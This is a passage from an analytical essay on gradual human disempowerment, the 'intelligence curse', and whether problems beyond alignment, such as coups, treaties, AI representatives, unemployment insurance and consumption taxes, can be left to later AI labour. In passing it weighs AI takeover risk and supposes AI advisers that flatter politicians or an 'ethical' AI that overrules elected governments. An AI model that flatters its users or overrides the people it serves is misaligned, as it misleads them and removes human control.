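The outcome could be mild or extreme. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure food, land or energy, and humanity could die out. Relative disempowerment requires only that AI does most of the work and people let it decide more and more. Absolute disempowerment also requires that every person and government with the means to help is unwilling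 or unable to do so.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine make a related argument about the people and organisations in power. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people produce taxes and profits or can threaten their hold on power. In their view, once AI produces the income, spending on schools and hospitals no longer pays for itself. They call this problem the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly.

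They expect the process to start with junior staff, much as in the ADP data. Companies would first stop hiring juniors, then dismiss the ones they have, then dismiss managers, from the lowest level up. In the most speculative version, some boards eventually find that their companies run better without any human staff. Regulation, trade unions and customers who prefer to deal with people could all slow this down.

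Oil states offer a test of the incentive, and the results vary widely. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by how threatened the rulers felt by their people.

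Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for every resident, and the whole population has benefited. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest and capable officials when it found oil. The comparison suggests that a government can neglect its citizens when its income doesn't depend on them, but won't necessarily do so, and that institutions matter most if they are in place before the income begins.

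AI could make matters worse than oil does. Oil states still need people to run ministries, armies and wells, and they know the oil may run out. Drago and Laine expect AI to take over those jobs and keep improving. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A shift towards that kind of dependence on taxes from AI companies would be an early sign of the curse.

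jesswhittles's blog post *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* argues that if nearly all work goes to AI, people may lose control over the resources they need to survive, so job loss could have the same outcome as the disasters that AI safety researchers worry about. A basic income would give people money within the present system, but not power. The post acknowledges that its argument depends on several things going wrong together: AI outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, firms automate most valuable work, and people lose high-level control of the AI systems that run the economy.

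### Could everyone lose power?

Critics answer that keeping people alive and comfortable would become so cheap that a few generous owners could support everybody else. Giving everyone today's average standard of living would, by definition, cost no more than today's world output, which would be 10% of the total if output grew tenfold and 1% if it grew a hundredfold.

This reply has two limits. First, if output has only doubled when most people lose their jobs, maintaining the same standard of living could take up to half of it, and AI companies may be bidding up the price of land and energy at the same time. Second, a low cost doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay it. Equatorial Guinea, for example, could have afforded to save far more children than it did. The reply is still a reason to think mass starvation is much less likely, because one willing government or a few willing billionaires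 would be enough to prevent it.

Some critics also argue that people could still find work beside superhuman AI because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But the principle does not guarantee a wage people can live on. If a machine does a clerk's work for a dollar a day, nobody will pay the clerk much more than a dollar. People who own land or shares could live on the income from them, as long as courts and police still protect property, but many people own very little.

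A more serious objection is that shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their own power. If their AI systems are aligned, they can ask which decisions would make them lose control and avoid those decisions. They need only be selfish to do this, even if they are unkind and don't cooperate with each other. On this view, some people would always remain in control unless the AI systems were misaligned, in which case the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

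Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument reply with a hypothetical contest between two companies. One tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, while the other gives the same instruction but requires the AI to keep the company's human owners in charge. The defenders argue that the first company wins because its AI has fewer restrictions, and that its owners lose control.

Whether this follows depends on how much the restriction holds a company back, and how often. An aligned AI could compete just as hard for the second company and leave its owners to decide only what to do with the winnings. If making the AI trustworthy delays the company by a month, it may lose some contests, but the delay happens only once. A setback that recurs every year is much worse. If careful companies grow 2% less each year than reckless ones, their relative size falls to about 36% of its starting level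 after 50 years and to 13% after a century.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Companies may have to check every new generation of AI, and good checks could stay expensive even if the systems are aligned. But aligned AI systems could do much of the checking, and governments could require it of everyone. So the cost may recur, but the argument that everyone loses power also assumes that governments and owners would watch the loss happen for decades without acting.

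The objection is much less comforting to people who own no AI company, because it shows at most that some humans would keep control, and those humans could be a few hundred owners. In a working democracy, voters would probably tax those owners, as they have taxed other rich people. But votes matter only while somebody would enforce them against the government. If AI systems run the police, the army and the election office, and obey only the people at the top, voters have lost that protection unless they have AI systems working for them too.

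Aligned AI therefore makes it unlikely that all of humanity would gradually lose power, but most people still might. If they did, their situation would resemble the aftermath of a coup, even though no one had broken the law.

### Which disruptions can rival a takeover

Superhuman labour would help a great deal with lost wages and, as long as people still mattered politically, with lost careers. But it might harm a population that was losing influence, because that labour is what makes the population unnecessary. A disruption can rival a takeover if it determines who commands the AI labour or leaves nobody alive to command it. Examples include a coup backed by a lasting lead in AI, a war that one side wins with such a lead, and the gradual exclusion of most people from power. A pandemic qualifies only if it comes close to causing extinction.

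Such outcomes also need to be nearly as bad as a takeover. Suppose a future without takeover has a 20% chance of permanent rule by a small group. Taylor and MacAskill's estimates of extreme concentration of power imply a range of roughly 13% to 25%. Let a future with such rule be worth 0.1 and any other future without takeover 0.6. Then v = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5. If the probability of takeover is 20%, cutting the chance of permanent rule by one point adds 0.8 × 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.004 to the expected value of the future. Cutting the risk of takeover by one point adds 0.005, only slightly more.

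If the small group would govern well enough for its future to be worth 0.4, the gain from reducing risk by a point becomes 0.0016 for permanent rule and 0.0056 for takeover, which is three and a half times as much. The value of preventing permanent rule relative to preventing takeover therefore depends heavily on how the rulers would behave, and citizens would have no power to remove them if they governed badly.

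## Whether disruption can be left to later AI labour

Many people who expect aligned superhuman AI labour would defer every problem except alignment, leaving the rest for that labour to solve later. Superhuman AI labour might prevent the disruptions that can rival a takeover, if it arrives in time and the people in charge want its help. But those disruptions mostly depend on who commands that labour.

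In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse state the argument for deferral before they criticise it. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person at almost every kind of thinking, and it has three premises:

1. The other problems arise only after superintelligence exists.
2. If superintelligence is misaligned, it takes over and the other problems no longer matter.
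3. If superintelligence is aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems.

If all three are true, alignment is the only problem that needs work now.

The formula V = (1 − p)v already accounts for premise 2, which reduces the value of improving v by only a fifth if p is 20%. The case for deferral therefore depends on the other two premises, which together imply that aligned AI would bring v to the same level whether or not anyone had prepared. If so, any work done on disruption today has a Δv close to zero.

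MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for many problems, such as the search for new drugs. Suppose a chemist working without AI would find a drug in 2029 and AI would find the same drug in 2031. The chemist would give patients two extra years of treatment, which may save lives, but from 2031 the world would be the same as without her work. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave nanotechnology and technology that shapes what people want mostly for later, because both will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion. They still want a few people to learn about these subjects now.

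### A hundred years of work in under an hour

Suppose ten researchers spend ten years working out how to support people who lose their jobs to AI. One million AI systems, each as productive as one of the researchers, could do the same 100 person-years of work in about 53 minutes. If their owners assigned only 0.1% of them to the problem, those thousand systems would need about 36 days, so the researchers' ten years of work would have given a head start of about five weeks.

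A million is also a cautious figure. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, which they say could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. With 20 million researchers, the 100 person-years would take less than three minutes.

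These calculations assume that AI can replace the researchers completely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research without that assumption. In the model, efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on the tasks AI can perform, and capability is the share of tasks it can perform at all. Greater efficiency is like having more AI researchers, but they still cannot do the tasks that only people can do. If such tasks make up 5% of the work on unemployment, perhaps interviews with people who refuse to talk to a machine, ten human researchers will need six months for that 5%, however many AI systems help with the rest.

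Researchers who work in parallel also duplicate one another's efforts. Suppose, for illustration, that quadrupling their number only doubles the pace. A million AI researchers would then need about 12 days to match ten people working for ten years, and a thousand would need a year. Some research also has to wait for events. A trial of whether retraining helps people keep their new jobs for a year takes at least a year.

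The number of AI systems the owners assign matters even more. If they assign 0.001% of the million to the problem, only ten systems work on it, and those ten need the same ten years as the people did. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an online essay, claims that AI companies are ignoring nearly all the problems that would remain after alignment, apart from some weak efforts at Anthropic. That may change once AI labour is cheap, since a government or charity could then rent a thousand AI researchers. But somebody still has to be willing to pay for the work, and AI companies may bid up the price because they want the same computing power for their own research.

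The labour must also be trustworthy. Premise 3 assumes that it will be, but a government in a crisis may not know whether its AI systems are aligned. One reader commenting on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objects that nobody has shown that people can align or control superintelligence. If they can't, the help will never come, and leaving a problem to later AI labour means abandoning it.

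### Why a finished design may come too late

Even perfect research does not protect anyone until people act on it. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads on its own, while a vaccine must be manufactured, delivered and given to each person. Suppose designing either one takes a year, and producing and delivering the vaccine takes another year. If AI cuts the design time to a day, the attacker's total time falls by over 99%, but the defenders' falls by only about half. The attacker could then design a new virus every day, while each new vaccine would still take a year to produce and deliver.

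Official procedures add further delay. During the COVID pandemic, the US drug regulator, the FDA, held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests this may be because the FDA has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. If infections double every five days, they multiply 64-fold in 30 days. AI could shorten the time spent checking data, but only officials or legislators can change the notice period.

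The gap may be much smaller where the defence is software. Chan and colleagues think AI could find and repair security flaws about as fast as it helps attackers exploit them, but that slow human organisations could still hold defenders back. For example, a hospital may have to test a repair before installing it on machines that keep patients alive. Manufacturing and delivery could also speed up once robots can build factories and do the work, but robots that capable may arrive years after AI that can design a virus.

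Unemployment insurance has the same problem as the vaccine. Suppose a country needs a year to design a new scheme, six months to pass the law, and a year to build the software and train the staff, for a total of 30 months. If AI does the design in a day, the rest still takes 18 months. If mass layoffs begin six months after AI becomes this capable, the first payments arrive a year late. AI might also write the software and handle most claims, which could cut the last stage from a year to three months. The payments would then be three months late, and many families would have run out of savings by then.

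So most of the research on unemployment insurance can be left to later AI labour, but the law and the benefit offices need to be prepared early. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments write emergency plans for labour-market shocks in advance and activate them when the evidence justifies it. But someone who cares only about the long-run future could accept late payments, unless the delays lead angry voters to elect a government that later refuses to give up power.

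### Coups and unequal access to help

Preventing a coup is much harder to leave to later AI labour, because a coup may happen before superintelligence exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a group could use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country or an AI company, and they expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover. AI systems that help a president or a general can start with an army, a budget and legal authority, which systems acting against everyone would first have to acquire.

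Their reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether a coup or an AI takeover would come first. A general who could stage a coup with AI may not want to, or may fear prison if it fails. Developers can train their systems to refuse to help. Misaligned AI might also find allies among ambitious people and gain the same starting advantages those people have. But deferring work on disruption is risky even if coups are only somewhat likely to come first, because a successful coup would determine who controls the later AI labour.

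If plotters take over a government in 2030 and aligned superintelligence arrives there in 2032, it will obey them. Premise 3 is true in this case, since people can use aligned AI to solve the problem, but those people are the plotters who caused it.

A comment under *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* distinguishes two meanings of "alignment". An aligned AI can be one that does what people want, which is the meaning used here, or one that works out what is ethical and acts on it. The second kind might refuse to serve a dictator, but the commenter thinks almost nobody is trying to build it. An AI that can overrule a dictator may also be able to overrule an elected government, and people would have to hope that its ethics were right.

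Access to AI can be unequal even without a coup. Journalists, courts and opposition parties will struggle to hold the heads of AI companies and a few politicians to account if only those leaders have superhuman advisers. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British officials who handled sensitive information could not easily use the best models available to the public. If a regulator gets a system a year after the company it regulates, it may approve things it doesn't understand during that year.

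Some people with access to AI advice will ignore it. Politicians can already consult impartial experts, yet they often choose advisers they know personally or who share their ideology. They could choose AI systems the same way and prefer one that flatters them. Superhuman AI labour can solve a political problem only if the people with authority listen to it. This is a weak point in premise 3 even for well-meaning governments.

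MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that AI will disrupt public debate before it can help anyone manage the disruption. Spreading a lie with AI requires only a system that writes convincingly. Newspapers and courts that use AI to correct the lie need the public to trust the system, and that trust may take years to build. The evidence is less worrying here than for coups, because AI may become able to correct false beliefs at about the same time as it becomes able to spread them. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. They expect AI to improve public reasoning overall, so the disruption may last only a few years.

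### Agreements that depend on not knowing who will win

Some remedies are available only before superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing, before either has built it, that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Neither country would know which side it will be on, a situation they call a veil of ignorance, after the term in political philosophy for choosing rules without knowing one's own position under them. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything might prefer a guaranteed 20%, but it would no longer have that reason to share once it had won.

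The bargain depends on risk aversion, which means valuing each extra share of resources less than the one before. Suppose the winner of a race gets 99% of the world's resources and the loser keeps 1%. Without risk aversion, a country with a 20% chance of winning values the race at its average result, 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 1% = 20.6%, so it would turn down a guaranteed 20%.

With risk aversion, the guaranteed share c that is exactly as good as the race satisfies

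c^(1−η) = P × 0.99^(1−η) + (1 − P) × 0.01^(1−η),

where P is the chance of winning and η measures how strong the risk aversion is. American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite in another context, set η at 1.4 for people's incomes. Applying it to countries is a stretch, but the result is striking. The country with a 20% chance of winning should accept any guaranteed share above about 1.6%. Its rival, with an 80% chance, should accept anything above about 16%. A split of 20% to 80% is therefore far better than the race for both. Even if each country wrongly believes that it has an 80% chance, the two together would demand only about 32%, which leaves plenty to divide.

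After the race, the losers would have nothing left to offer the winner in exchange for a larger share. If the winner kept to a split that gave it 80%, it would give up 19 percentage points and gain only a clear conscience. It would have no reason to sign a new treaty either, even though aligned superintelligence could draft a fairer one than any diplomat.

A treaty will not restrain a country that becomes strong enough to ignore every other. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make credible commitments that bind the winner, and suggest that AI might help. The best time for a treaty may therefore be a short period when AI can already help check compliance but neither side has clearly won. Diplomats who wait until then to start talking could easily miss it. Some leaders might also refuse any split, because they want to rule the whole world and regard 80% of it as failure.

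The same logic applies within a country. Today, almost every American might support rules to stop a tiny group from taking complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could form such a group, those people will have more reason to oppose the rules and more power to block them.

Other opportunities expire because people work to slow schedules. An American president elected in November 2028 will normally stay in office until January 2033, whatever happens in AI, so voters and party members who want a cautious person in the job by 2031 have to act by 2028. Training also takes time. Even with an AI tutor that explains arms control very well, a minister still reads and thinks at human speed, and may have only a few weeks to learn what an expert learned over years.

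Early agreements can also set a pattern for later ones. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last major agreement had stayed in force, practically unchanged, for nearly 60 years. If the next one lasts half as long, its rules on who may claim resources in space will apply during any intelligence explosion before the late 2050s. Governments would then be using rules they wrote for satellites and a few mining companies to govern a vast new economy.

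Sometimes an early agreement makes deferral possible. For instance, governments could agree that nobody may send probes to settle other star systems for now. That would keep open the question of how to divide the stars until people could think about it with the help of superintelligence.

### Alignment first, everything else second

Some people who fear gradual disempowerment divide humanity's task into two phases. Phase 1 is to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse. Phase 2 is to find a stable way for people to keep control of the future while AI becomes better than they are at nearly everything. On this view, alignment would not be enough, because even if every AI system obeyed its user, humanity would still have to get through Phase 2. This raises the question of whether Phase 2 can wait until Phase 1 is over.

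AI could probably help more safely with Phase 2 than with alignment, because people who ask AI to solve alignment have to rely on it before they know how to make it reliable. If they succeed, they can then ask an AI they trust how citizens can keep their influence. Preventing gradual disempowerment therefore looks like one of the safer tasks to hand over to AI.

But the phases overlap. During Phase 1, a company might release a powerful model that anyone can copy, and nobody could then recall the copies. A government might automate its army, and the soldiers it replaced could no longer refuse orders. A government that treats alignment as part of a race for national supremacy also decides, without much debate, whom the aligned systems will serve. A few people acting in haste might therefore make most of the choices that matter for Phase 2 before it begins.

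It is also uncertain whether more intelligence would solve Phase 2. If several countries in an arms race each had a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might find a deal that human negotiators had missed. They might also compete to make threats they could not take back, or advise a weaker country to reject any compromise because it would lose its independence later anyway. Aligned AI might solve Phase 2 quickly if cooperation gets easier as everyone becomes more capable, but a million more advisers on each side could make the deadlock worse if cooperation gets harder. Which of these is true matters more for deferral than the number of AI researchers does, and nobody has good evidence either way.

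Work done now might not succeed either. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* argues that if AI transforms the world within ten years, direct research will not solve these problems in time. It lists eight, including gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment and the welfare of AI systems. Philosophers have made little progress on comparable questions in 300 years. Failure on even one problem could be catastrophic, and if each had an independent 50% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all eight would be 0.4%.

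This is too pessimistic about disruption. Many of the useful tasks, such as passing a law or limiting who can command an army, are practical and don't require settling a philosophical question first. One commenter similarly argues that most of the problems on the list look solvable. Partial success also counts, because a country that prevents a coup but handles unemployment badly is much better off than one that fails at both.

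The essay favours pausing AI development, as does *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*. In one version, developers could build AI at about human level, then stop and use its labour on the remaining problems before anyone builds superintelligence. AI will probably get better at AI research sooner than at philosophy, so without a pause the intelligence explosion would come before those problems were solved. A pause would make deferral much safer, because AI could work on the problems without them getting worse in the meantime. It is doubtful that governments could agree on one, as the essay concedes.

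Without a pause, how much to discount early work depends on the problem. Let q be the probability that later AI labour would do the same job in time if nobody did it now. Early work then keeps 1 − q of the value it would have if no help were coming. For q to be high, capable AI has to arrive before the deadline, its owners have to assign it to the problem, and people have to act on its advice. If each of these has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, q is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, and early work keeps about half its value. At 95% each, q is about 0.86, and early work keeps about a seventh. Research on how to design benefits may be close to the 95% case. For a treaty that has to come before anyone wins, q may be close to zero, because the deadline falls before the AI labour would be available.

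In the earlier example with p = 0.2 and v = 0.5, work on disruption had to raise v by 0.625 points to match a one-point cut in takeover risk. If q is 0.5, the work would have to be good enough to raise v by 1.25 points if no AI help were coming. The choice between working on a benefit formula and working on a benefit office therefore matters more than it may seem, even though both belong to the same problem. Alignment research also needs a discount, to the extent that AI can do it and people can trust the results.

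## What early action on disruption could achieve

Superhuman AI labour could redo most of today's research on disruption in days, but the research alone would not change who owns AI companies, who can retrain their models, or what support people without work are legally entitled to. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) proposes the three measures he thinks would do most to help people keep their influence: requiring AI companies to let others retrain their models, giving everyone an AI system that acts on their behalf, and making the public more aware of what is coming.

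Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on the post and warns that it took less effort than his usual work. He doubts that gradual disempowerment would kill huge numbers of people or leave every human powerless, though he finds it quite plausible that a small group would end up with most of the power. He considers misalignment the larger risk and works on that instead. His list is advice for people who have already decided to work on gradual disempowerment.

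### Retraining other companies' models

The company that trains a leading AI model also decides whom it serves, and customers can do little more than give the model instructions. Greenblatt wants mandatory interoperability, a law or industry norm that would require AI companies to let outsiders customise their models in depth. The main method is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the numbers inside a finished model.

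A trade union, for example, could hire a specialist firm to turn a leading model into an adviser loyal to the union's members. The specialist would send its training examples and methods to the AI company, which would train and run the adviser on its own computers. The company would keep the model and charge for each use. Independent inspectors would check that the company had not tampered with the training. In a more robust version, the company would give copies of the model to several secure third parties, which would run the service.

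Many specialists could then compete to build the most trustworthy adviser without spending billions on their own models. Greenblatt compares this to telecoms rules that separate the owner of a network from the firms that sell services over it. He would still want a filter against help with biological weapons, and he would limit the company's right to ban customers, because a company that can cut off the union's adviser at will still controls that adviser.

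A commenter under the post objects that AI companies are powerful because they make large profits and keep their strongest models to themselves, and that fine-tuning changes neither. Another replies that competition among specialists could lower prices and divert some of the profit. To address the withheld models, Greenblatt proposes pressing companies to release new ones more often. Otherwise, a union's AI adviser could be perfectly loyal but a year behind the one its members' employer uses.

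### A representative for everyone

An AI representative is an AI system aligned to one person that advises them and acts in their interest. It could invest a nurse's savings as skilfully as a bank invests its own money, warn her that a proposed law would make her vote meaningless, or tell her when she is about to do something she would probably regret. Greenblatt thinks most of the problem would be solved if everyone had a competitive and aligned representative early enough, but he is unsure whether good ones would arrive in time.

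Public awareness supports the other two measures. People who have seen what AI can do are more likely to demand interoperability and to bargain while they still have power. Greenblatt suspects that AI capability will rise too fast for awareness to achieve much, but thinks people who expect slower progress should value it more highly.

Greenblatt gives lower priority to diffusion, the spread of AI into firms, governments and daily life. Drago and Laine favour tools that make human workers more productive, so that employers need them for longer. Greenblatt replies that businesses already have huge incentives to build such tools, and that the tools also speed up AI development. If the tools keep programmers useful for an extra year but bring full automation forward by a year, the programmers are no better off.

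Laine replies in the comments that the direction of technology depends heavily on what particular people believe and build. He thinks culture accounts for closer to 50% than 5% of the race towards AI agents that replace workers. Another commenter estimates that over 99% of AI's economic value lies in automation. If that is even roughly right, there is little room for a different path, and a charity that funds better tools for workers is competing against almost the entire industry.

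Greenblatt is also sceptical of small models that people run on their own computers, because he doubts they could compete with big companies' models. Forcing companies to publish their best models would solve that, but anyone could then use them to build weapons. He calls redistribution and the defence of democracy good causes that probably offer less leverage now, but he doesn't say why.

### Would representatives protect anyone?

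The longest reply to Greenblatt argues that AI representatives will become good enough only when it is too late. While AI is weaker than skilled people, the result depends on the user's skill, so a corporation's lawyers will get more out of a model than a warehouse worker will. Once AI is good enough that the user's skill no longer matters, it can also do the worker's job, and he has lost his bargaining power.

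An AI system that can find an illegal clause in a tenancy agreement may exist years before one that can stack shelves, so a shelf stacker could get useful help from AI while his employer still needs him. The objection that AI will be able to replace workers as soon as it can help them is stronger for office workers, because a system that can handle a complicated legal dispute for them can probably do their jobs too.

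States and companies will also have AI representatives, and theirs will be better. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised this point under Greenblatt's post and then developed it in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025). He asks readers to imagine that people hold 60% of the power to act in the world, and companies and states hold 20% each. If everyone gets AI, those with more money can buy more of it. A person who sues a large company today already faces a better legal team, but can sometimes outwit the company because both sides think with human brains. A person relying on a cheap model is unlikely to outwit a company with an expensive one.

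Companies' AI systems can also share information and pursue one goal, while citizens' representatives serve millions of people who disagree. One of Kulveit's commenters replies that representatives could still coordinate much better than people do now, at least where their users share values. Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of how unequal intelligence affects bargaining. His research group tried to study it by having AI systems negotiate with each other, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. That experiment would be cheap compared with most of the measures discussed here, and its result would show whether representatives are worth the remaining effort.

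Relative strength probably matters less for some tasks than others. In a lawsuit, the stronger side gains whatever the weaker side loses. But if a bank has charged a customer twice, even a weak adviser can prove it from the statements, however capable the bank's system is.

The scheme could also be captured by whoever trains the representatives or pays for the computing power of people with no income. A government might require every representative to put the law before its user, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the law. As a safeguard, Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests that opposition parties and foreign allies should be able to audit the AI systems a government uses. Rivals would also have good reason to check citizens' representatives for hidden loyalties, but they would need people who knew how to find them.

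Finally, good advice is of little use to people with nothing to trade. If robots do all the work a labourer could do, even good advice from his representative can't make an employer need him.

Another reader replies that "the powers that be" are not a single group. American politicians, companies and courts pursue different interests, and anyone who wants to change a law needs allies. Some groups would try to corrupt a system of representatives, and others would defend it. This weakens the fear of capture, but rivalry protects ordinary people only if some rival gains from their support. Unlike parties competing for votes, AI companies competing for a defence contract have no reason to offer a labourer anything.

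Representatives would do the most for people who still have a vote, some savings or a legal claim to income. Kulveit similarly thinks that representatives would help at the margin but that people also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

### What economists could agree on now

Preparing income support is harder when experts disagree about whether anyone will need it. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, sorts these experts into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large share of office work within about a decade. The "patient" expect the change to take several decades, because AI is unreliable and firms reorganise slowly. The "excited" expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys.

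The camps disagree about how fast firms will adopt capable AI and how fast new jobs will appear, and each can point to evidence. In March 2026, expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than a professional's on 83% of a set of office tasks that took people about seven hours on average. That month, the best system tested on freelance projects lasting several days matched human quality on only about 4%. Stronger models have appeared since, but success at tasks is still a poor guide to how quickly a bank or a hospital will reorganise around them.

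Tawil argues that all three camps could support better data on how firms use AI, along with trials of short training courses and wage insurance. Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. If a clerk moves from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one and the scheme covers half the difference, she receives $10,000 a year for a limited time.

American research on workers displaced by trade suggests that such payments raise long-term earnings, while studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. Training has a worse record. The effects of one large American programme faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete, and AI could make skills obsolete faster. Both measures depend on workers finding other jobs, so they would lose most of their value if AI replaced nearly all work.

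### Income support that starts automatically

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes separate plans for American unemployment rates of about 5%, about 10% and above the historical record. The rate was 4.3% when the company published the framework in June, according to Fortune (2026). In the 10% plan, the priority is longer unemployment benefits. A federal programme from 1970 already extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it often starts late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests an extension that begins automatically in every state.

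OpenAI has proposed a similar plan, in which temporary benefits, wage insurance and cash payments would begin once measures of job loss crossed a set level, Brave New Coin reports. The company describes the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "early and exploratory".

A trigger based on unemployment can miss people who lose their jobs and stop looking for work. Suppose 43 people in a workforce of 1,000 are unemployed, a rate of 4.3%, and AI then displaces another 80. If all 80 look for work, unemployment rises to 123 out of 1,000, or 12.3%, and a 10% trigger starts the payments. If half of them give up looking, those 40 no longer count as part of the workforce. The rate is then 83 out of 960, or 8.6%, and the payments don't start, although just as many people have lost their jobs. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages and the share of people in the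 workforce too.

Eligibility causes similar trouble. OpenAI would direct some help to workers affected by "industry-specific displacement". The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares this to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme with restrictive entry rules. A clerk might be unable to prove that she lost her job to AI rather than to a weak economy. Graduates who cannot find a job have often not worked enough to qualify for ordinary unemployment benefits, and Anthropic would add a separate payment for them.

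A temporary scheme can also become unsuitable if unemployment persists. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) distinguishes a short rise in unemployment, when support should help people move to new jobs, from a lasting shortage of work, when the usual worry that benefits discourage people from working matters much less. Anthropic similarly suggests that payments should move towards a common minimum if unemployment lasts for years, because paying people according to their former earnings becomes harder to justify.

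### Taxes that do not depend on wages

These payments need funding, and the US federal government raises most of its revenue by taxing labour. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood report that payroll taxes supply about 36% of federal tax revenue and the individual income tax about 49%. About a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income, so labour supplies about 36 + 0.8 × 49 ≈ 75% of the total. If AI replaces workers, revenue falls just as more people need support.

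In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend moving towards taxes on consumption, meaning what people spend. They show that a constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth, both at a rate of t ÷ (1 + t). A 25% consumption tax is therefore equivalent to taking 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20% of both. Someone who owns $1 million of shares in an AI company could buy only $800,000 worth of goods with them.

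In a hypothetical economy, output is 100, wages are 60 and people spend 70, including tax. AI then doubles output, while wages fall to 20% of output and spending falls to 50%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Revenue from a 25% wage tax | 15 | 10 |
| Consumer spending, including tax | 70 | 100 |
| Revenue from a 25% consumption tax | 14 | 20 |

When output doubles, the wage tax raises a third less money, while the consumption tax raises over 40% more. But this result depends on how much output grows. If output had tripled, wages at 20% of output would still have been 60, and the wage tax would still have raised 15.

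A consumption tax on its own takes a larger share of poor people's income because they spend nearly everything they earn. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government returns the money as an equal payment to everyone. If that payment were $6,000, a person who spends $20,000 a year would pay $4,000 in tax and gain $2,000 overall. Someone who spends $200,000 would pay $40,000 and lose $34,000.

Even this tax may eventually fail. If AI systems ran companies and reinvested almost everything in data centres and power stations, there would be little human spending to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount future consumption, commonly put at around 4%. Until then, they advise against taxing robots or computing power used in production to raise revenue, because such taxes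 discourage useful investment.

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, argues that fears about the tax base are overstated and warns that shifting taxes from labour to capital could slow AI adoption and reduce research. This objection is weaker against a consumption tax, which does not tax investment, than against the taxes AI companies have suggested. Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a basic income. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council, though he and Lockwood say the company did not influence their analysis.

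### Owning part of the AI economy

Governments could also make sure most people own some of the capital that replaces their labor. The American government has begun to open investment accounts for children at birth. Anthropic wants to extend these accounts to all working-age adults, starting with young people and workers in jobs exposed to AI, and to allow shares in AI companies to fund them. The company says the accounts must start before any disruption is visible, because they need time to grow.

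Small deposits would not replace a wage, however early they start. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 becomes about $1,400 in five years and $3,400 in eighteen. Even if AI multiplied the original deposit by a hundred, to $100,000, withdrawing 4% a year would provide only $4,000. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per resident, enough to pay each resident about $12,000 a year at the same rate. A fund for 340 million Americans would need about $100 trillion to match that.

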